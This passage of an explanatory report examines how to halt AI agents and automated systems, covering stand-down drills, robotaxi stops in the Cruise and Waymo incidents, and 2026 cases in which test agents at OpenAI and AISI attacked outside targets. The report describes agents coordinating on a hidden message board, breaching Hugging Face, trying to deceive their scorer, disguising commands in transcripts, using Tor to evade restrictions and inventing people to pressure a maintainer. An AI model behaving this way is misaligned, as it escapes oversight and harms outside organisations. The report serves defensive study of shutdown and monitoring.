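| Processes | A background script goes on deleting files | End the agent and every process descended from it |
| Credentials | Another program uses a copy of the agent's key | Revoke its keys and close its open sessions |
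| Queued jobs | Defender isolates a laptop that comes online two days later | Cancel waiting orders from a staff account |
| Sub-agents | A helper keeps working on its share of the task | Keep a list of helpers and halt them together |
| Network links | A process that nobody knew about still sends commands | Block connections to the tools and to the model |

No single measure in the table is enough. Cutting the link to the model prevents the agent from planning anything new, but a script it has already started can keep running without the model. Revoking the agent's account prevents it from sending new orders to Defender, but orders already waiting there may remain. Because the agent can no longer cancel them, staff need their own account with permission to do so.

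Short-lived credentials are useful because, in some systems, a credential works until it expires, even after staff disable the account behind it. At the security agent's usual pace, an eight-hour credential would allow about 670 more actions and a 15-minute one about 20. The system that receives the agent's orders enforces the expiry, so the limit holds even if the agent's own computer is out of control.

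The NCSC counts keys, permissions granted to outside services and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. The hospital should list them before the pilot starts, because someone woken at night to stop the agent won't find them all.

### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill tests the whole list. Staff halt a working agent on purpose, then check that everything it started has stopped. The hospital could run one on spare laptops:

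1. Staff give the agent several jobs at once. It has an isolation in progress, another waiting for a laptop that is switched off, a sub-agent looking up a user and a script running in the background.
2. Someone who doesn't know the agent well gives the stop order from a phone, using only the written instructions.
3. Staff record when the last action took effect. They take the time from Defender and the staff directory, because the agent's own report may be wrong.
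4. They try the agent's old credentials from another computer.
5. The next day they switch on the laptop that was off and see whether Defender isolates it.
6. They restart the agent and check that it doesn't repeat finished work.

The fifth step is easy to skip because everyone thinks the drill is over by then, but a ten-minute drill can't reveal an order still waiting in Defender.

Staff should repeat the drill with the harness frozen and again with its network connection cut, since a stop that depends on the harness will fail in both cases. A few drills can't show that a stop is highly reliable, because even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 14%. But many of the gaps Khan found appeared every time he created the right conditions, and a single well-designed drill is enough to find such faults. The hospital should run the drill again after any change to the harness,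 the tools or the agent's permissions.

### A stop the agent can't change

A drill doesn't show what happens if the agent has altered its own stop rule. Suppose the hospital keeps the rule "halt after five failures" in a settings file on the agent's computer, and the agent has permission to edit files there. While trying to clear an error, the agent might change the five to 50, even if it doesn't intend to avoid a shutdown. Some coding agents have similarly removed the code that reported their errors.

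The stop should run under a different account from the agent, preferably on another machine, and the agent should have no permission to edit the stop's rules, restart it or read its keys. The NCSC similarly advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the framework, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. Metere applies this separation strictly, requiring an administrator's signature to change the length of a lease and, in full deployments, keeping the signing key inside a hardware device.

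Keeping the breaker separate from the agent works well against an agent that edits its settings, but not against one that reports success when it has failed. The breaker still needs a failure count from independent checks.

An attacker may also gain access to the operator's controls. In one of Metere's tests, an attacker took over the web page an operator uses to manage the agents and sent a command that was within the permitted limits. The system carried it out before detecting the intrusion. Someone with the same access to the hospital's stop control could switch off its security agent just before an attack, or switch it back on after staff had halted it. Anyone on call should be able to halt the agent easily, but restarting it or changing its limits should require a second person to confirm the request from a different device.

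## Robotaxis that stop when they are unsure

A stop can work as designed and still do harm, because the situation it leaves may be dangerous. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence of this, because no other AI system has such a long public record of both staged deployment and automatic stopping.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, nobody is at the wheel to take over, so the car has to stop somewhere it is unlikely to cause a crash or be hit. Engineers call this stopped state the minimal risk condition. The risk is minimal only among the options the car still has. Stopping at the kerb is usually safer than stopping in the middle of a lane, but a badly damaged car may not get that far.

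Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, matched the car's response to how much driving ability it had left. The investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator describe five levels:

| What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|
| A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under tighter limits, then returns for repair |
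| A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over, parks and switches on its hazard lights |
| Loss of part of the main driving system | Slows gradually, steers away from places such as junctions, and parks |
| Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

These levels cover faults inside the car. They don't help when the equipment works but the software misjudges the car's surroundings. Cruise had separate rules for what to do after a collision, and those rules failed in October 2023.

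### Who grants each step in California

A robotaxi company starts with a safety driver behind the wheel, often in a small area and at limited hours. It then removes the driver and later expands the area and hours. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for testing and deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

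According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy cars commercially. It must also present a structured argument, called a safety case, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

If a test covers 50,000 miles without a serious injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one serious injury per 17,000 miles. Cruise drove more than five million miles before one of its cars injured a pedestrian. At a rate of one such injury per five million miles, a 50,000-mile test has a 1% chance of including one. The safety case therefore has to address rare faults, because the mileage requirement is likely to expose only common ones.

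Since April 2026, the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without withdrawing the whole permit. It may revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

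Cruise hired the engineering company Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking at the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. A human driver would probably have hit her too. What the car did next was avoidable:

1. It ran over her and came to a stop 1.8 seconds after the impact.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over.
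3. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.
4. At 5.8 seconds, the software registered that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. It treated this as a fault in the car and ordered an immediate stop, which took another three seconds.

The software misidentified where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that track objects could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

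Better pedestrian recognition wouldn't have fixed this. The car did stop classifying her as a person, but its collision rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person anyway.

The outcome depended on a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would normally have let it stay. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped.

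Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle standing in traffic can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software didn't confirm that before moving. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the car moved off before a remote worker could look. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

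A better rule would keep the car still after any collision with something other than a vehicle until a person had checked the cameras. The car might block a lane for a few minutes, but such collisions are rare enough to justify the delay. The dragging finally ended when a much cruder check on the wheels stopped the car. That check didn't depend on the software's mistaken interpretation of the collision.

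### Twenty-two days before the suspension

When Cruise met the DMV and other agencies on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, staff played or tried to play the full video at the DMV meeting, but a poor internet connection probably interrupted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. They had planned to show the video without describing the dragging and wait for questions.

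In another meeting that day, the video played properly, and city officials immediately asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. In the weeks between, Cruise was discussing an expansion of its San Francisco fleet with the DMV.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's vehicles would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and because the company's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. Cruise had to stop driverless testing until it corrected the problems. It later closed its robotaxi business, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

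Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. That finding deserves some caution, since Cruise was the firm's client and the firm didn't interview the regulators. But even an honest omission undermines staged deployment, because a regulator can't restrict a company's permission to operate in response to a failure it doesn't know about.

### Waymo's cars in the power cut

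On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis run by Waymo stopped in the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested traffic.

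Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company had not tested them with this many cars requesting them at once.

Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). That averages about two stops per vehicle.

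People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The true number of delayed emergency responses may be higher. The SFMTA, which runs the city's transport, said in comments to the CPUC that San Francisco's records couldn't give a complete picture.

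The city also struggled to reach the company. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony that one city employee spent nearly an hour on hold. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused service at 6 pm, but Lurie apparently didn't learn this until after 8:24 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

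### Too few workers or no signal

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed confirmation and had happened in the six hours before the service paused, the workers would have received about 19 requests a minute. Seventy workers could handle that rate if each request took less than three and a half minutes.

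So either the requests took a long time to answer or arrived in bursts, many of the 70 workers were busy with other cities, or something else delayed the cars. The mobile network also failed, which may have caused the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treats the loss of contact with remote workers as a central risk, and CBS News reports that cars lost contact when the network went down.

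The cause matters because extra workers can't help a car that has no connection. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophes. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues for less human involvement and says the cars could have pulled over without a mobile signal. Cummings' proposal would help with a backlog, while Riggs' would help with both a backlog and a lost connection if the cars judge dark junctions well on their own.

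Waymo chose something closer to Riggs' approach. It sent its cars an update with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Whether fewer confirmations make the cars safer depends on how often remote workers overruled a car that was about to make a mistake, and Waymo hasn't given that figure. If this happened once in 10,000 requests, the confirmations probably did more harm than good in the power cut, but if it happened once in 100, removing them could cause crashes.

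### What happened in 2026

The DMV and the CPUC looked into the power cut, but neither appears to have published a conclusion about its cause by mid-November 2026. The DMV's April rules do address several of the problems. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, meet standards for remote staff and report immobilised vehicles. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. That order would do little to move a car that has lost its connection or is blocked by other stalled cars.

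On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after a fireworks display. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Waymo blamed congestion, so the December update wouldn't necessarily have helped, but one event had again disabled many cars at once.

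In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. This penalty was narrower than the one it had given Cruise. The order followed incidents in which cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These cars made the opposite error from those in December, continuing when they should have stopped or turned away. A company that makes its cars less hesitant has to watch for this error too, although no public evidence connects it to the December update.

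Waymo stopped its fleet in a better way during a storm the next day. It followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Flooding reportedly stranded two cars. A flood and a power cut are hard to compare, but sending cars back to the depot early leaves fewer on the road to block junctions.

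### When every car stops at once

It is reasonable for a single robotaxi to stop when it is unsure, because other drivers can go around it. Stopping can be dangerous, though, when the same problem makes hundreds of cars in one district unsure at once.

Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, and each is stopped in the road 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. On average, eight are stopped at any moment, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.01% of the time. If a power cut then stops half the fleet, 400 cars block the streets at once. Tests of one car at a time would never reveal this risk, however many miles they covered.

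Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis in December were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers handle each car separately.

A fleet therefore needs a shared threshold, as the hospital group's ten agents did. In this example, once 20 cars have stopped, the company could keep other cars out of the district and park the ones inside that can still move, well before the number stopped reaches 400.

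### When requests exceed the people

Asking a person for help works only while people can answer requests as fast as they arrive. Suppose ten remote workers each take a minute per request on average, so together they can answer ten a minute. The table shows what happens if requests arrive at random.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after an hour | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost none | Under a second |
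| 9 | About 6 | 40 seconds |
| 11 | About 60 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | About 300 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | About 600 | 1 hour |

Going from nine requests a minute to 11 makes the wait nine times as long, and it keeps growing for as long as the rate stays above ten. A company that has only ever seen nine a minute may think it has enough staff. The backlog also outlasts its cause. After an hour at 15 requests a minute, a return to the normal five leaves 300 cars waiting, and clearing them takes another hour. (The longest queues in the table are somewhat too long, because a car that is already waiting can't send a new request.)

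The company could employ 16 workers to keep up with 15 requests a minute, but on a normal day 11 of them would have nothing to do. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests. If one person can confirm that the traffic lights are out across a district, each car there doesn't have to send its own request.

### The hospital's queue

An agent that stops and refers the matter to a person whenever it is unsure creates the same kind of queue in the hospital. Suppose a routine software update makes 200 laptops look suspicious within an hour one night, and the agent refers every alert to the on-call person, who needs five minutes for each. After the first hour, that person has cleared 12 alerts and has almost 16 hours of work left. Any real intrusion could be among the alerts still waiting, and under a fail-closed rule the other 188 laptops would still be cut off. Besides capping isolations, the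 hospital should group alerts with the same cause so that one decision settles them all, and call a second person when the queue passes a set length. It should also decide in advance what happens to each type of laptop if nobody answers within, say, ten minutes.

The hospital's security agent differs from a robotaxi in several ways. A robotaxi parked at the kerb is safe and endangers almost nobody, but a security agent that halts may leave an attacker at work, so the hospital has no equally safe way to stop its agent. An attacker can also flood the queue on purpose, whereas a power cut affects robotaxis only by accident. Recovery may be easier for the hospital, which can often release 200 laptops with a single command, while stranded cars may have to move one by one. The hospital has no equivalent of the DMV to take away its agent's authority after a failure, so it needs to give that power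 to somebody who didn't choose the agent.

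## The agent incidents of 2026 and the shutdown plans that followed

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, went beyond their tests and acted against real organisations and people. OpenAI and AISI could both halt their agents, but AISI didn't know for up to three days that it needed to, and OpenAI had several warnings before it acted.

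Both tests measured how well agents can hack. In OpenAI's, an agent had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. Both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work so they could see the models' full ability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July the company started experiments with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

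On 8 July, the agents gained internet access for the first time since OpenAI rebuilt its systems that month, according to the company's technical report. The report dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. The agents copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to a timeline relayed by the blogger Dubach. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

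OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, eleven and a half days after that first internet access, and concerned unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 that day, more than five and a half hours after the alarm, and connected the activity to Hugging Face only the next day. Before the stop began, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. All of this happened more than half an hour after the alarm, so a quicker stop could have prevented it.

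Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A stand-down drill is meant to find versions left running like this.

### Three warnings before the attack

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

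The third warning did lead to a stop. Agents overloaded the internal service that supplied them with software, and it went down on 4 July. The next day, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

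In circuit-breaker terms, OpenAI closed the breaker without a half-open test. It had repaired the service, but the agents still had the same habits and many of the same unsolvable tasks. A closely watched trial with a small batch of agents on the hardest tasks might have revealed this before the full restart. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they had little reason to suspect the agents.

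These response times come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the company detected or handled the incident, and OpenAI set the period they studied. They also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

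AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. They hadn't escaped from its isolated machines. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. If it hadn't, AISI might have taken longer to notice anything through its general monitoring.

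| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in force | Isolated test machines, no direct internet access, general security monitoring | Isolated test machines, general security monitoring |
| Safeguards missing | Misuse filters, review of risky actions, monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Misuse filters, limits on internet use, monitoring designed for the test |
| What raised the alarm | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Data leaving through Tor |
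| Time to detection | 11.5 days from internet access | Up to about three days |
| Time from alarm to stop | Over 5.5 hours before staff began stopping runs | All runs ended within an hour |

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public offers of help and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

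### Whether a failure counter would have fired

Failure was clearly a factor in OpenAI's incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before July, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

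A circuit breaker might not have stopped the agents. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, and that some agents had held the right flag for days while they attacked Hugging Face. A counter of wrong answers would probably have stayed near zero. If the agents had submitted their flags, the harness would have recorded successes and reset the counter.

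OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the agents' behavior, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In either case, a count of wrong answers does not measure the relevant behavior.

The harness could count failed commands instead, but hacking is largely trial and error, so shutting down the agent after five failures in a row would often stop legitimate runs as well as dangerous ones.

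AISI's published summary doesn't include a count of the failures before each action, so readers can't determine from it whether automatic shutdown after repeated failure would have prevented those actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. In others, the agent misbehaved although it had everything it needed. A failure counter might have helped in the first group, but there would have been fewer failures to count in the second. The maintainer's refusal was a visible failure, but it came after the agent had submitted the malicious code.

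### Triggers that fit the two incidents better

The table compares some other triggers. The judgements are inferences from the published accounts, since neither organisation tested these rules.

| Trigger | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| No model has ever solved the task | Would have flagged 198 tasks before the test began | Little use for a new challenge |
| A limit on reasoning or time | Would probably have kept many agents off the message board | Unclear |
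| First attempt to get around a network limit | Would probably have fired, since the network refused at least one agent before it found a way around | Might have fired when an agent turned to Tor |
| First account, post or message on an outside site | Would have fired before the break-in if monitoring saw the traffic | Would have caught the fake identities and the approaches to real people |

The first trigger is a count of failures for each task across all runs. An agent's own count restarts at zero in every run, so it would have left out the earlier attempts, all of which had failed. OpenAI would want to know if a stronger model could solve any of these tasks, so it couldn't simply delete them, but it could have run them separately, under tighter isolation and with staff watching.

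A limit on reasoning has a similar drawback, since OpenAI allowed so much reasoning in order to measure the models' best performance. The last two triggers interfere less with that measurement. An agent doesn't need to write to a stranger to prove that it can break into a test machine, so the run can end the first time it tries to write to one.

The hospital's rule for attempts to isolate laptops outside the finance office works the same way. The hospital should also send staff every alert of a type that its agent has never resolved correctly, whatever the agent reports.

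### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning text of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not of models in these evaluations. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers any work with tools.

The monitor is itself an automated system that looks for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the process then has these steps:

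1. The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run.
3. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this step in August.

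The eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Until then, shutdown still requires a person to act.

The third step matters most because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, responders knew that the activity was real and saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, a real alert of the highest severity leads to a pause without staff having to predict how much harm the agents will do. It is not known whether OpenAI would have rated the June alert that severe.

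If an alert takes the full time allowed at both stages, the agents still have an hour to act. By Dubach's count, Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of more than 140 an hour. An hour's delay would have been acceptable on 9 July, when the agents were still two days from reaching Hugging Face's production systems, but far too long on 11 July, when they were collecting its keys.

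OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do worse on the next incident.

For its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 purpose-built simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and 20 in none. Running it again wouldn't help with those 20, so an automatic shutdown also needs triggers that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

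The agents' records may be unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small faked passages in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Network records would be a useful second check because the agent can't write to them.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert on one in 1,000. At half an hour per alert, staff would spend ten hours a day reviewing 20 false alerts. They will be tempted to declare alerts false too quickly, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

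OpenAI can pause when in doubt because halting an evaluation harms nobody. The hospital's agent protects computers that are in use, so if doubt lasts 30 minutes, the hospital should suspend only the agent's ability to isolate machines.

### Bringing the work back in stages

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release.

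OpenAI is lifting these stops gradually, approving each job separately with conditions on the test environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. Lower-risk security tests also had to wait for approval. In late August, some research was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold so that smaller runs could test the new safeguards first.

This is staged deployment after a failure, and it corrects the mistake of 7 July, when all the cyber evaluations resumed after a repair to one service. OpenAI hasn't published the results a job must achieve before resuming, so outsiders can't tell how strict the stages are.

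OpenAI also tested the effect of its ordinary product safeguards. With the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, though any one of those seven could still have found a way in. OpenAI sells these products and ran the tests itself, and it describes some of the results as preliminary.

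### The bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful commercial models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so after a serious incident.

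Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could justify an order, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate, so officials might first have a company disable one capability or restrict access. The company would carry out the order itself, because the government would have no switch of its own.

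The bill covers systems that used over $100 million worth of computing in training and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

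The bill probably wouldn't have applied to either July incident. It covers only systems offered to outside users, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test and mostly used an unreleased model, and AISI's were in a government-run test. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. That description would be more accurate if the bill also covered internal tests.

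Timing is another limit, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about three days. A government order could prevent a second attack or end a long one, but the company would have to stop a fast one itself.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes two other proposals, both less developed. California published recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The outline of a federal SAFE AI Act, released a day later, would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither is law, and Bureau of AI points out that the summaries don't specify what evidence would justify using these powers.

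Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 will require these systems to be resilient to errors, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

None of these measures, as described, requires automatic shutdown. The American proposals rely on an official's order, and Article 14 relies on the person overseeing the system. An organisation could comply with all of them and still have nothing that stops an agent when nobody is monitoring it.

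The American bills also face political obstacles. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that President Trump had said before the election that he would veto their legislation if they won. However, AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate.

### The case for a mandatory stop

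Backers of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a company has to build a shutdown mechanism before it needs one, and that no law requires it to. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, says Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast. He expects developers that can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets.

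OpenAI's experience supports the first argument better than anything in the backers' own statements, because market pressure alone hadn't produced a fast and complete stop at one of the world's leading AI companies. OpenAI needed more than five hours to begin stopping a test and ten days to find the last version of the model. A month later, it was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company.

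Critics doubt that the switch is the hard part. One of them, Marlin, calls detection "the real bottleneck" in Computer Weekly and asks who decides on a shutdown, how fast, and what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. Marlin also warns that criminals could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge an order, and that American orders cannot reach people running open or foreign models.

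The July incidents support only part of this. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' behaviour and an hour to end it, so most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its delay was in deciding to stop. A legal duty to have a shutdown switch would not have solved either problem, but a duty to test the switch and to name who must use it and when might have helped OpenAI.

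A false alarm could do more damage in the wider economy than in a laboratory. If an order shut down a model that runs security agents at 500 hospitals, all 500 would lose their agents at once, much as a power cut stopped hundreds of robotaxis. To address this, officials can require a switch to a backup or an earlier version under the AI Kill Switch Act. Each hospital would have to give the replacement less authority at first, as with any fallback model.

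### Limiting or redirecting an agent

Permissions and isolation have an advantage over any stop, because they work before anybody notices a problem. All 19 actions that AISI recorded took place on the live internet. If AISI had limited its agents to an approved list of download sites, they could have taken few or none of these actions. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is building finer network controls and live monitoring.

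Limits aren't enough by themselves. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through flaws nobody knew about. The company concluded that no single control is reliable and that it needs several independent ones. One of those should be a shutdown mechanism that is ready before a capable agent gets past its limits.

Some products combine the two. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and that blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim buyers should test with a drill. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic version in 2024, in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence, much like a lease on the agent's hardware. It would require chips that resist tampering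 better than today's do, and cooperation among the countries with access to them.

An organisation can also try to redirect an agent towards something harmless. This avoids the half-finished work a sudden halt leaves behind, and the agent may still do something useful. In training, OpenAI is rewarding its models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Ozer and Nti's coding tests, an instruction to act similarly eliminated cheating.

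On the message board, one agent paused because it doubted that attacking Hugging Face was within its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. If a message can steer an agent to safety, an attacker may be able to steer it towards harm just as easily, so redirection is a poor substitute for a block in code.

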